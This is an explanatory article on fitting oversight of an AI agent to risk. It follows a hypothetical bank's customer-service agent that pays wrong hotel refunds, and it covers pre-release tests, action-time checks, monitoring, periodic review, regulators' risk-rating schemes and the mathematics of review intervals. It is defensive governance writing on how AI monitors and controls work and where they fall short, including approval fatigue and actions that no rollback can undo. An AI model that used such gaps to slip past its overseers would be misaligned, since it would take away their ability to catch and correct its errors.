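# Matching AI controls to risk: checks before deployment, at the moment of action, during operation and at periodic review

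## Four points at which an AI system can be checked

Auditors and risk managers use the word "control" for any measure that prevents, stops, detects or corrects a harmful act or an error. Organisations have long placed controls on their staff, such as requiring a second signature on a large payment or comparing the books with the bank statement each month. An AI system that can move money or change records needs controls for the same reason staff do. An organisation can check such a system before releasing it, at the moment it acts, while it runs, and at scheduled reviews. The difficulty is deciding how much to check at each point, and for which actions.

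A hypothetical bank runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can use the bank's systems as well as talk. The agent answers questions about balances, changes customers' addresses, pays refunds and closes accounts. It takes 2,000 actions a day, most of them routine.

### One fault, from release to repair

On a Monday the bank gives the agent a new instruction to refund one charge when a customer reports a duplicate and the account shows two charges of the same amount from the same business. Whoever wrote the instruction forgot that a hotel may place a hold on a guest's card at check-in and take the payment at check-out, so for some days the account can show two identical lines although the guest has paid once. The agent cannot tell a hold from a payment. The bank pays these refunds immediately from its own funds and claims the money from the business some weeks later. Suppose ten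 hotel guests a day report the second line as a duplicate and each gets $180.

| Day | Stage of the fault | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It exists | The new instruction goes live. No hotel guest has asked yet. |
| 3 | Something triggers it | A guest reports a duplicate charge, and the agent proposes a refund of $180. |
| 3, a second later | It does harm | The payment system sends the money. |
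| 3 to 22 | It spreads | The agent pays 200 such refunds, $36,000 in all. |
| 23 | Someone discovers it | A hotel chain receives the bank's first claims and objects. |
| 23 onwards | The bank corrects it | An engineer withdraws the instruction that afternoon. Asking 200 customers for the money takes months. |

The detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and its discovery by someone who can stop it. Here it was 23 days, and the bank was losing money for 20 of them.

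Preventive controls are the checks that the bank completes before it releases or changes the agent, while all the design choices are still open. A tester who tries a hotel bill finds the fault in an afternoon. The bank can also decide that the agent will not pay refunds at all, or only small ones. Koch (2026) argues in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* that checks on live actions work best when designers have already narrowed what the agent can do, so limiting refunds also helps the later checks. But a test before release cannot catch a case that nobody thought to test, or a problem caused by a later change. If the hotels had altered their billing in June, a perfect test in March would have missed it.

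An execution-time control works in the second or so between the agent's proposal and the payment. A rule, another model or a person examines the proposed refund and allows it, blocks it or passes it on. This is the last chance to stop the $180 from being paid. Blocking one refund leaves the faulty instruction in place, though, so the agent will propose the same refund to the next hotel guest. The error is also hard to spot from a single case, because one refund of $180 to a real customer looks much like any other. Koch argues more generally that an agent can look harmless at each step while the whole sequence is unacceptable. He would keep execution-time checks mainly for cases where the relevant facts are available before the action, the rule is clear-cut, the interruption is tolerable and a later review would come too late. Checking whether a refund exceeds $500 meets these conditions,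 but checking whether the customer is entitled to the money often doesn't.

Continuous monitoring can still limit the number of wrong refunds after the first one has been paid. It automatically collects and examines telemetry, the records that a running system sends out about its inputs, actions and results. A program that counts refunds by type of business would show hotel refunds rising from day 3. If it raised an alarm on the morning of day 5, and someone switched off refunds before that day's first request, the bank would have paid 20 wrong refunds ($3,600) instead of 200, though it would still have to try to recover those 20. The program can only make this count if the type of business is recorded.

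Periodic review is a scheduled examination by management, auditors, the board or validators, who are specialists in testing models that other people built. It is close to useless for stopping this particular fault. If the hotels had said nothing until a quarterly review on day 90, the bank would have paid 870 wrong refunds, or $156,600, even if the reviewers spotted the problem within the hour. But reviewers have time to find out why no tester tried a hotel bill, whether other instructions rest on the same bad assumption, and who agreed that the agent could pay out on a customer's word. They can then change the tests, limits and alarms.

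### Older ways of dividing the same ground

Auditors were classifying controls before anyone built an AI agent. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and also writes the rules for their internal controls. In GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, whose current edition dates from 2025, the main difference between preventive and detective controls is timing. A preventive control keeps an unwanted event from happening, while a detective control discovers the event afterwards, in time for somebody to correct it. Auditors often add corrective controls as a third class, but GAO treats correction as part of detection, because discovering a problem is of little use if the repair comes late. The repair may deal with the event (asking customers to return the money) or with the process behind it (rewriting the instruction), and the bank needs both on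 day 23.

The auditors' term "preventive" covers more than checks before release. A rule that blocks a refund one second before payment is also preventive in GAO's sense, because it keeps the event from happening. For AI systems it helps to separate the two, because a check before release can change the system, while a check at the moment of action affects only that action. Continuous monitoring is a detective control. Periodic review resembles what GAO calls separate evaluations, which an agency carries out from time to time, partly to find out whether the ongoing monitoring built into its daily work is effective.

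GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first. They are generally the cheapest, and they spare the agency what auditors call "pay and chase", which means sending money out, finding the mistake and trying to get the money back, which may be impossible. The hotel refunds are a small example of this. If an agency cannot put a preventive control in place, GAO advises making detection stronger and faster. Putting prevention first seems right for refunds, but less obviously right for an agent whose worst mistakes may come in situations that nobody foresaw, since a bank can only prevent mistakes it has imagined. GAO's use of "generally" allows for such exceptions.

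This division into four is a useful way to organize practice, and no standards body has made it a standard. Koch, an independent researcher, also uses four layers, but different ones: governance objectives, design-time constraints, runtime mediation and assurance feedback. The governance layer holds goals, thresholds and the names of the people responsible, so it contains no checks. The assurance layer combines telemetry and audits, although telemetry can raise an alarm within minutes and an audit may happen once a year. In his worked example, a purchasing agent needs a person's approval for any purchase above €5,000, which is a check at the moment of action. The fairness of the agent's supplier rankings falls mainly to design and later audit because nobody can state it as a precise rule. Koch presents this as a design method that still needs testing on real deployments, and he says the €5,000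 threshold is an illustration and comes from no standard.

The four points also overlap in practice. A log entry is created at the moment of action, but people may read it a month later. Dividing checks into these four points is useful because each corresponds to a different stage of the fault, and so to a different amount of damage that the bank can still avoid.

### How often, how deep, and for what

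Control cadence is when and how often a control operates: once before release, at every action, continuously, or at set intervals. Control intensity is how deeply it checks and how much authority it has to stop what it checks. Someone who calls for "tighter controls" could mean more frequent or more intense ones, and a control can be one without being the other.

A $500 limit checked at every refund is frequent but about as shallow as a check can be. It would have passed all 200 hotel refunds. A deep but infrequent check might have three auditors spend two weeks each year reading conversations and working through the agent's decisions by hand, with the power to stop it from handling refunds. The bank can change intensity or cadence alone. It could raise the intensity of the first check by replacing the limit with a person who reads the whole conversation, or raise the cadence of the second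 by holding the same audit every quarter. A manager who confuses the two can easily respond to an incident by doubling the frequency of a check that was never deep enough to find the fault.

A check can also be deep but have little authority. For example, a monitoring program may go through every record the agent produces but have no power except to send an email.

How often and how intensively an action should be checked depends first on risk materiality, which is how much it would matter, to the organisation and to others, if this use of AI went wrong. GAO uses a similar term, "significance", which managers estimate from the size of the impact, its likelihood and the nature of the risk (fraud, for instance, or an unusual transaction). GAO defines impact by its effect on the agency's own objectives. Risk materiality also includes the effect on others, because a bank that considered only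 its own objectives might count a wrongly closed account as the loss of one customer's fees, when the customer may have missed a rent payment because of it.

Reversibility is a separate factor: how completely the organisation can undo an action, and at what cost. The bank can correct a wrong address in a minute, unless it has already posted a new bank card there. It can ask for a mistaken refund back and will get some of the money. It can reopen a closed account, but it cannot make a rent payment that failed last Friday arrive on time. All of these mistakes become harder to undo with time, so the detection delay matters a great deal. Koch uses reversibility as one of his tests for where a control belongs. A mistake that is hard to undo favours a check before the action takes effect, while an audit may be enough if people can correct the mistake later.

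The two properties often go together, but not always. A $5 refund sent to the wrong person may be impossible to recover, but the loss is trivial. Showing a thousand customers the wrong balance for ten minutes is much more serious, but the bank can fix most of the harm with one correction.

### Patrols and alarms

A review can start on a scheduled date or in response to an event. Political scientists call the first kind "police patrol" oversight and the second "fire alarm" oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, wrote about the US Congress, which hands work to executive agencies and then has to find out how they are doing it. In police patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of the agencies' work on its own initiative. In fire alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let outsiders complain, and it steps in when they do.

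McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers alarms, and that a legislature that waits for them is not necessarily neglecting its duty. Patrols are expensive, whereas with alarms the people who suffer the harm do much of the searching. The drawback is that something must go wrong first. Brookings (2016) describes fire-alarm oversight as what Congress does when something has gone badly wrong, usually with news coverage.

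The metaphor reflects an older worry about delegating work to someone who knows more about it than you do. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe two camps in *Learning from Oversight*. Some scholars assume that expert officials will use their knowledge to mislead legislators, so legislators who delegate give up control. Others see how much oversight takes place and assume that it is enough. A bank with an AI agent cannot safely make either assumption. In particular, it can learn very little from the amount of oversight until it knows which harms that oversight would detect.

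A scheduled review of the agent is a patrol. An event trigger, which is a change or incident that starts a review early, works more like an alarm. The comparison is loose, because a new version of the model can also trigger a review before anything has gone wrong or anyone has complained.

An alarm of the congressional kind works when somebody suffers the harm, notices it and knows whom to tell. A customer whose account the agent closes by mistake will phone the day she finds out, but one who receives $180 too much has good reason to keep quiet. In the hotel case, the hotels raised the alarm only because the bank had tried to take money from them. If the bank had written off small refunds without claiming them, no outsider would have had reason to complain, and the fault would have continued until the bank's own monitoring or a patrol found it.

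### What a check costs

Checking everything at every point, as deeply as possible, would delay customers and could make reviewers less careful. Suppose that a person at the bank had to approve each of the agent's 2,000 daily actions, and that each approval took one minute. The approvals would take a little over 33 hours a day, more than four people could do in full working days. Customers would have to wait even to see their balance. Reviewers would spend most of their time on harmless requests, and people who approve harmless requests all day tend to stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. The hotel refund would be one request among hundreds, and it would reach a reviewer who had already been clicking "allow" for hours.

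A check on a balance enquiry takes up the reviewer's attention as well as paid time. That leaves less attention for refunds and closures, so the checks that matter get weaker as the others multiply. Saving on checks also has consequences, which in the hotel case were a $36,000 cost and months of awkward letters. GAO accepts that managers will weigh costs against benefits, but does not accept cost alone as a reason to go without controls. The bank has to use more of its money, its customers' patience and its reviewers' attention on a $5,000 refund or a closure than on a balance enquiry, and it needs a defensible way of deciding how much more.

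## How the risk of a system, a use and a single action is rated

Banks faced a version of this problem before they had AI agents. A large bank runs many statistical models, for example to estimate how many borrowers will default, and its validators cannot examine them all equally closely. So the bank rates the models' risk and spends more of the validators' time on those with high ratings. Financial supervisors in several countries have written down how they expect banks to do this. Their methods are a good starting point for rating an agent, but they mostly produce one rating for a whole system, and the customer-service agent does four very different things.

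### Exposure, purpose and inherent risk in the American guidance

The most explicit scheme is in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2026 with the two other federal bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaces guidance from 2011, which asked for a review of each model at least once a year.

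Two models at the hypothetical bank illustrate the scheme. One predicts how many of the bank's mortgage customers, who owe it $8 billion in total, will default. The other predicts how many customers will phone each day next week, so that a manager can decide how many staff should answer calls.

The bank starts with exposure, meaning how much its decisions depend on the model's output. It can often measure this, for example by the size of a portfolio. The exposure is $8 billion for the mortgage model and some hours of staff time for the phone model. The bank then considers purpose, which is a matter of judgement. The agencies generally regard a model as riskier if the bank uses it to meet a regulatory requirement or to manage its financial risks, and the mortgage model probably does both. Exposure and purpose together determine materiality, but either can be enough to make a model material,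 so a model for a tiny loan portfolio may still need close oversight if a regulatory report depends on it.

Next the bank assesses the model's "inherent risk", the agencies' term for weaknesses that come from its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. If the mortgage model is a simple formula that validators have tested on twenty years of defaults, and the phone model is a complex neural network with only eight months of data, the phone model has the higher inherent risk.

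The bank then considers inherent risk together with materiality to judge the overall size of the model risk. The agencies offer no formula for this step, but the comparison is clear for these two models. An error in the phone model makes customers wait longer, while an error in the mortgage model may leave the bank with too little money set aside for bad loans. A modest weakness in the mortgage model therefore matters more than a serious one in the phone model. The agencies accept that, for an immaterial model, a bank can do as little as keep track of it, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material. They also warn that a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if someone misuses it, for example by using a forecast meant for next week's staffing to decide whether to close a branch.

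Finally, the bank assesses its models as a group, because they may share data, assumptions or methods, or use one another's results. If five models use the same forecast of house prices, each may pass its own validation, but all five may go wrong at the same time if that forecast is wrong.

In general risk management, inherent risk is the risk before controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. The American agencies use "inherent risk" more narrowly, to mean a model's weaknesses, leaving aside what the bank uses it for. Two banks could therefore give a model the same "inherent risk rating" and mean quite different things by it.

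This guidance does not apply directly to the customer-service agent. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and its partners exclude generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly, and leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. Even for ordinary models, the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices caused by poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

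So the scheme can guide the rating of an agent only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest on exposure. The mortgage model produces an estimate, and a person or another system decides what to do with it, whereas the agent issues the refund itself. The agent's exposure therefore depends on everything the bank's systems would let it do, including things it has never done. If an agent closes ten accounts a day but could close all of them, its exposure is closer to the total number of accounts than to ten.

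### How Canada, Singapore and the European Union rate AI

*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers models that use AI and has no exclusion like the American one. A language-model agent seems to fit its definition of a model, and OSFI expects models that make decisions autonomously to become more common. Institutions are to rate each model on quantitative factors, such as the size and growth of the portfolio and the possible financial or operational impact, and on qualitative factors, including complexity, autonomy, the reliability of the input data and the effect on customers.

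OSFI is much more specific than the American agencies about what a rating is for. The rating should determine the frequency, scope and intensity of independent review and of monitoring, how much documentation the model needs, how senior its approver must be, and how soon the rating is checked again. One rating therefore sets both control cadence and control intensity. OSFI names no intervals or job titles, so a bank still has to decide how many months and what level of seniority a "high" rating calls for.

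These ratings use inherent risk, meaning the risk before controls. OSFI wants institutions to consider residual risk too, because the difference between the two shows how much the controls are supposed to achieve, but it does not expect residual risk to determine how a model is overseen. Oversight based on residual risk could lead institutions to remove controls they still need. For example, if the bank rated its agent "low" because a person approves every account closure, the rating would justify fewer checks, and somebody might then drop the approval on which the rating depended.

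In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, consulted on draft guidelines for AI risk management. According to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), which reproduces the MAS announcement, MAS proposed that institutions assess risk materiality by impact, complexity and reliance, and make controls proportionate to the result. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* adds that institutions were to assess materiality before and after controls, using one consistent method for all their AI.

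MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, lists AI agents among those forms. The final guidelines keep the draft's assessment of risk materiality, which Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026) includes among the duties of the first phase. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) gives two examples of the factors to consider, the potential consequences of poor performance and the autonomy the institution has given the system. Consequences correspond to the draft's impact, and autonomy is close to reliance. The newspaper's examples do not include complexity, which is weak evidence that MAS dropped it.

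Institutions have until 7 October 2027 to set up board oversight, an inventory of their AI and a way to assess its risk. Controls such as testing, monitoring and human oversight are due by 7 October 2028, as The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports. This order makes sense because a bank needs risk ratings before it can make its controls proportionate to them. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents, which suggests that MAS considers that part unfinished.

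Under the European Union's AI Act, the bank does little of the rating itself because legislators sorted uses of AI in advance. They banned a few practices, imposed strict duties on high-risk uses, required disclosure in some other cases, such as when people are talking to a machine, and left most of the rest alone. AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, education, policing and judging a person's creditworthiness. The creditworthiness entry excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

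Refunds, address changes and account closures are not on that list, so the high-risk duties probably would not apply to the bank's agent, even though it can cut off a customer's access to her money. If the agent also judged who should get an overdraft, that use alone would probably make the system high-risk. A fixed list makes ratings predictable and hard for an optimistic owner to dispute. But it covers only the uses that legislators thought of, and it does not distinguish a $5 refund from a $5,000 one.

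All four approaches take into account what people do with the software. The same language model can draft a party invitation and close an account, and it would be strange to give both uses the same rating. But most of these definitions treat the agent as a single use, even though its actions differ almost as much.

### Rating the agent's four actions

Five properties separate a dangerous action from a harmless one.

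The factors used to rate an action's risk include reversibility, value, effect on outsiders, sensitivity of data and novelty. Value is the money directly at stake. Effect on outsiders is what the action does to people outside the bank, starting with the customer. Sensitivity of data concerns the information the action reveals or sends somewhere new. Novelty is how far the action differs from what the bank has tested and what it has already seen the agent do.

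Suppose the agent's 2,000 daily actions consist of 1,700 answers about balances, 200 address changes, 90 refunds and 10 account closures. A risk tier is a class of systems or actions that receive the same controls. The bank might assign these four types of action to tiers as follows.

| Action | Reversibility | Value | Effect on outsiders | Sensitivity of data | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a balance question | Easy to correct a wrong figure, impossible to take back a disclosure | None directly | Usually slight | High | Low, once the customer has proved who she is |
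| Change an address | Easy until the bank posts something | None directly | Slight at first, serious if an impostor asked | High, because later letters go to the new address | Medium |
| Pay a refund | Partial and slow | From $5 to $5,000 | The bank may reclaim the money from an innocent business | Moderate | Medium, or high above $500 |
| Close an account | The account can reopen, but missed payments stay missed | The whole balance | Severe for a customer who depends on the account | Moderate | High |

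The table has no column for novelty because the same kind of action can be novel on one occasion and familiar on another. Refunds are familiar, but every refund under the hotel instruction was novel during the instruction's first days. If the bank had moved refunds under any new instruction up a tier for a week, a person might have read the first twenty together and had a fair chance of noticing how many came from hotels.

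The rating of an action should reflect what it makes possible as well as the money it moves. No money moves when the agent changes an address, but if an impostor requests the change and asks to close the account a few days later, the bank may post the closing cheque to him. A closure soon after an address change therefore deserves more suspicion than either action alone.

Any single tier for the whole agent would give some actions the wrong level of control. If the bank rates the agent by its most common action, the tier is low, and ten customers a day could lose their accounts with no more checking than a balance question gets. If it rates the agent by its worst action, all 2,000 actions receive the controls meant for closures. A medium tier would be too strict for 1,700 actions and too lax for the ten that matter most. With separate tiers, a person could spend ten minutes on the conversation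 behind each closure, which would take 100 minutes a day. Glancing at all 2,000 actions would take 33 hours.

The agent still needs an overall rating for decisions that cover the whole system, such as whether to release it, who signs for it and when to review it. It seems right to base that rating on the most dangerous thing the agent can do, which also gives its designers a reason to remove powers it does not need. If engineers block the agent from closing accounts in the bank's own systems, instead of merely instructing it not to, the inherent risk falls because the agent no longer has that power. If they leave the power in place and add a human approver, only the residual risk falls, and only while the approver pays attention.

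### How scores go wrong

Many organisations would turn a table like this into numbers. The obvious method, scoring each property from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous) and taking the average, can give badly wrong results. The bank might score the closure of an account with $40 in it 5 for reversibility, 1 for value, 4 for its effect on outsiders, 2 for data and 1 for novelty, which averages 2.6. A refund of $4,000 to a customer from a business that the bank deals with every week might score 2, 5, 2, 2 and 3, an average of 2.8. The refund comes out as the riskier action because the account's low value offsets most of the irreversibility of closing it. Yet the bank will probably recover most of the refund, while the owner of the $40 account may have a salary arriving tomorrow and rent due on Friday.

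Letting the highest score decide the tier fixes this example but creates another problem. A $5 refund that the bank can never recover would score 5 for reversibility and join the top tier. Every answer to a balance question would join it too, because a disclosure can't be taken back. If nearly everything is in the top tier, the tiers no longer separate high-risk actions from low-risk ones.

A better method combines reversibility with the size of the harm by estimating how much harm remains after the bank has done its best to repair it. If *H* is the harm from a wrong action and *r* is the share the bank can repair, the remaining harm is *H* × (1 − *r*). This is $5 for the $5 refund with no recovery, and $800 for the $4,000 refund if the bank gets back 80%. The closure is harder to rate because *H* is whatever the customer loses when her salary bounces and her landlord goes unpaid, not $40.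 If the bank enters $40, the result is as bad as the average was, so the formula only helps if *H* includes other people's losses. Those losses are also the hardest to put in dollars, so for actions like closures it may be more honest to assign the top tier by rule than to calculate a figure.

A score for one action also doesn't account for how many actions there will be. The hotel refunds added up although each was below the $500 limit, and a customer who wants $5,000 can stay within that limit by asking for ten refunds of $500. The bank therefore needs to rate and limit running totals per customer, per day and per instruction.

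The aggregate risk in the American guidance also matters here, because an agent's mistakes can share a cause. Suppose that 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong, or an average of 0.9 a day out of 90. If the mistakes are independent, more than two occur on only about one day in sixteen. If a single shared fault causes them all, every refund might be right on 99 days out of 100 and all 90 wrong on the remaining day. The average is still 0.9 a day, but the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is more than nine times as large. In reality a shared fault is worse, because it does not disappear overnight. An agent is especially prone to such faults because every conversation runs on the same model and the same instructions. Human clerks would make different mistakes from one another, although they too can all follow the same bad memo.

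The person scoring an agent may have an interest in the result. The agent's owner wants it in service, and a high rating brings more documents, a more senior approver and a later release. The rating can come out low without anyone lying, because most of the scores are judgements and each can be tilted slightly towards a lower rating. To counter this, OSFI lets reviewers who are independent of the developers challenge a rating, and has whoever approves the model affirm it. The Federal Reserve and its partners ask for "effective challenge" from people with expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change. Standing matters because a junior validator may be right that the agent belongs in a higher tier and still be unable to move it there. If reviewers have looked at a hundred ratings and never raised one, either the owners are unusually candid or the reviewers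 have given up challenging them.

A correct rating can also become wrong as the system changes. Suppose the bank's agent could only answer balance questions when it started in January, and the bank rated it low. Engineers added address changes in March, refunds in June and closures in September. Each addition looked like a small update to a low-risk system, but by autumn the low rating covered an agent that could cut people off from their money. OSFI expects institutions to revisit ratings regularly and after an event trigger, such as a fall in performance or a material change in the model's use, data or infrastructure. The event triggers matter most for systems with low ratings, because under E-23 the rating determines how soon the institution reassesses it, and a system wrongly rated low may wait longest for the correction.

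### Tools too small to rate

The practical objection to these ratings is that they create paperwork for tools that could hardly hurt anyone. A large firm may have hundreds of small AI features, many of them inside ordinary office software that it bought for other reasons. If a bank found 400 and spent two hours rating and recording each, the job would take one person 20 weeks, and part of it would need redoing whenever a supplier changed something. The same specialists would have less time for riskier systems, such as the agent that closes accounts.

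In its reply to the Singapore draft, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms in Asia, told MAS that its members strongly supported the aim of responsible AI adoption. But The Straits Times reports that respondents wanted to know how to handle AI embedded in other products and whether basic policies would be enough.

MAS answered that basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to have a material adverse impact on the institution, its customers or other stakeholders. One such policy is a rule against typing confidential or client information into the tool. MAS gave drafting and proofreading emails, summarising notes of internal meetings and designing marketing materials as examples of suitable uses. The Canadian and American supervisors make similar allowances. OSFI lets institutions exempt models of negligible risk from most requirements if somebody approves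 and tracks the exemptions. It still asks for a record of each exempt model with six items, including an owner and a rating. The record for a model with more than negligible risk needs eleven further items.

This seems a sensible threshold, but applying the exemption still involves rating, because deciding that poor performance would not matter is a quick judgement of materiality. The test also covers only how badly the tool might perform. A program that summarises meetings perfectly can still send the notes to an outside supplier, which is presumably why MAS's example of a basic policy concerns confidential information. Marketing is the least obvious of the three examples, because a wrong interest rate in an advertisement could mislead thousands of customers.

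An exemption also applies to a particular use, and staff can change the use without telling anyone. A clerk may start using a tool that tidies internal notes to summarise customers' complaints, and a colleague may then decide the complaints from the summaries. The software is the same, but a mistake in it can now lead to a customer being wrongly refused a refund.

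## How often to check: the cost of delay against the cost of review

The bank can tell from a risk rating that refunds need closer review than balance answers, but not whether to review them weekly or yearly. Engineers and statisticians have studied the same question for factories and machines since the 1950s. Their simplest answer balances the cost of reviewing against the harm a fault does before anyone finds it.

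### The simplest inspection model

Suppose that faults begin in the agent at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, and that each does harm worth *h* a year until somebody finds it. A review costs *c* and finds every fault present. The bank holds one every *T* years, so reviews cost it *c*/*T* a year. A fault is as likely to begin just after a review as just before the next one, so on average it lasts for half the interval and does harm of *h* × *T*/2. With *r* faults a year, the total is

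yearly cost = *c*/*T* + *r* × *h* × *T*/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(*r* × *h*))

Suppose a review costs the bank $4,000, two faults occur a year, and each undetected fault does $1,000 of harm a day, or $365,000 a year. These inputs are illustrative, as are all the bank's figures in this section. The best interval between reviews is √(8,000/730,000) = 0.105 years, or about 38 days. The bank would spend about $38,000 a year on reviews and lose another $38,000 to faults before a review caught them.

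Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Case | Best interval | Yearly cost at that interval |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 38 days | $76,000 |
| Harm of $100,000 a day | 4 days | $764,000 |
| Eight faults a year | 19 days | $153,000 |
| Reviews cost $16,000 | 76 days | $153,000 |

Because of the square root, a use of AI that could do a hundred times as much harm needs reviewing only ten times as often. It still costs ten times as much to run, which is a good reason to look for a cheaper way of finding its faults than a $4,000 review.

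The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the estimates. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the yearly cost by only 25%, and the bank would have to misjudge the fault rate by a factor of four to make an error that large. *An Approximate Approach to the Economic Design of x̄ Charts* (Cox, 2013) reports that in a more detailed model, too, increasing the interval well beyond the best one adds little to the cost. *Design & Application of Economical Process Control Charts* (Murthy and Rambabu, 1997) studied two iron foundries and found their designs relatively insensitive to errors in the cost estimates. The bank can therefore round 38 days to a month or six weeks, but not to a year, which would cost $369,000, nearly five times the minimum.

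### Where the formula comes from

The mathematicians Barlow, Hunter and Proschan studied this problem in 1963 for equipment that can fail unnoticed until someone inspects it, such as a standby generator. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* sets out the standard version, which assigns a cost to each check and to each unit of time a failure goes undetected. It also includes the cost of replacing the failed unit, but that doesn't affect the best interval here because the bank has to repair each fault however often it checks.

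A failed generator can't fail again until somebody repairs it, whereas the agent can have several faults at once. For a generator that fails at a constant rate, the exact best interval *T* solves *e*^(*rT*) − 1 − *rT* = *rc*/*h*. The textbook replaces the exponential with the first three terms of its series, 1 + *rT* + (*rT*)²/2, which gives the square-root formula. With the bank's inputs, the exact answer is 37 days, compared with 38 from the square-root formula. The gap is small because 38 days is short compared with the six months between faults.

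If the failure rate changes with age, the best times to check are no longer evenly spaced. The 1963 method for finding them is to guess the time of the first check, calculate the rest and adjust the guess until the schedule works. Later authors proposed shortcuts, and Kaio and Osaki (1988) compared several of them numerically with the exact schedule.

The other source is a 1956 paper by the statistician Duncan about control charts. A factory measures a few items at regular intervals, plots their average, and looks for a fault if the average falls outside set limits. Singh and Khanday, in *Economic Design of X̄ Control Chart Under Measurement Error*, restate his model and derive an approximate best interval from it:

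*T* = √((*c* + *a*)/(*r* × *h* × (1/*p* − 1/2)))

Here *p* is the chance that a check reveals an existing fault, and *a* is the average cost of false alarms per check. If every check finds the fault and none raises a false alarm, then *p* = 1 and *a* = 0, so the last bracket equals one half and the formula becomes the one for the generator.

### Reviews that miss faults

Duncan's version suits the bank better because no reviewer finds everything. On average, a fault arises half a review interval, *T*/2, before its first review. If each review finds it with probability *p*, finding it takes 1/*p* reviews on average, so the fault remains for a further 1/*p* − 1 intervals. The mean delay is therefore *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). *Shewhart control chart* (Ho, 2023) gives the same formula for the average time between a shift in a process and the signal.

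If the bank's reviewers find only half the faults at each review, the mean delay rises from half an interval to one and a half. The best interval falls from 38 days to about 22, and the yearly cost rises to $132,000. If the bank assumed its reviewers missed nothing and kept the 38-day interval, it would pay $153,000 a year.

By the same arithmetic, a $12,000 review that finds everything, held every 66 days, costs the bank as much in total as a $4,000 review that finds half, held every 22 days. The more thorough review would therefore be worth up to three times the price of the other.

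But the formula assumes that each review has the same chance of finding the fault, even if earlier reviews missed it. If the reviewers' checklist omits hotel bills, the second review will miss the hotel refunds for the same reason as the first. A detection rate of 50% could then mean that the first review finds half the faults and later reviews never find the rest. More frequent reviews would not help with those, but a different reviewer or method might.

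False alarms, by contrast, lengthen the best interval between reviews. If one review in ten wrongly flags a sound instruction, and clearing it costs $10,000, the average cost of a review rises to $5,000. The best interval for a review that finds everything then rises from 38 days to 43.

Duncan also counted the time needed to inspect a sample and to trace the cause of a fault. That time adds to the harm but doesn't change the best interval much. If the bank's reviewers take two weeks to report, each of the year's two faults does another $14,000 of damage, which more frequent reviews won't prevent.

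### Faults that would come to light anyway

A fault may also become apparent before anyone reviews it, as happened with the hotel refunds when the hotels objected. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* studies systems that fail first and display symptoms later. In the simplest case, the delay is fixed. Suppose somebody always complains 20 days after a fault begins. Without any reviews, two faults a year would cost the bank $40,000, much less than the $76,000 it would pay under the 38-day schedule, so routine reviews would not be worth holding. With these inputs, reviews save money only if faults would otherwise stay hidden for more than about 38 days. This threshold equals the best interval between reviews, and the two would be equal for any other inputs to the simple model.

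Reviews are therefore most useful for faults that nobody has a reason to report, such as overpayments. An imperfect review is even harder to justify. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* derives a test of whether inspection is worthwhile from the penalty costs and the chance of detecting a failure. The bank may still want reviews for other reasons, such as finding out why its tests missed the fault, but the model does not include those benefits.

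### Harm that no review can reach

Some harm happens in full at the moment of the action. If each fault does such harm worth *K*, the bank loses *r* × *K* a year, whatever the value of *T*. Even if the bank reviewed the agent every hour, the first customer whose account was wrongly closed would still miss a rent payment. A review can only limit how many more customers are harmed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks might not work for agents either, and may be impossible to use where the action is irreversible.

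Only a check before the action can reduce this harm. The check is worth making when

chance of harm × loss × catch rate > cost of the check + cost of the delay + cost of wrongful blocks

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the check stops. The loss is the harm that would remain after repair, including customers' losses, plus the cost of the repair.

Suppose an action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000, which is an expected loss of $50. A check that catches 15% of such cases saves an average of $7.50 per action, and one that catches 90% saves $45. Suppose the check takes a person ten minutes, which costs the bank $10, and the delay costs the customer $2. If the reviewer wrongly blocks one harmless action in fifty, at $50 each, that adds about $1. The total cost is then $13, so the check is worthwhile at a 90% catch rate but costs more than it saves at 15%. The section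 on human approval under load covers measured catch rates.

The bank will rarely know that the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, but it may only need to know that the chance is above roughly 1 in 3,500. Above that level, this check saves more than it costs at a 90% catch rate. If a wrong answer about an account balance could lose $20, with the same 1-in-1,000 chance, even a perfect check would save only two cents on average, far less than a minute of anyone's time costs.

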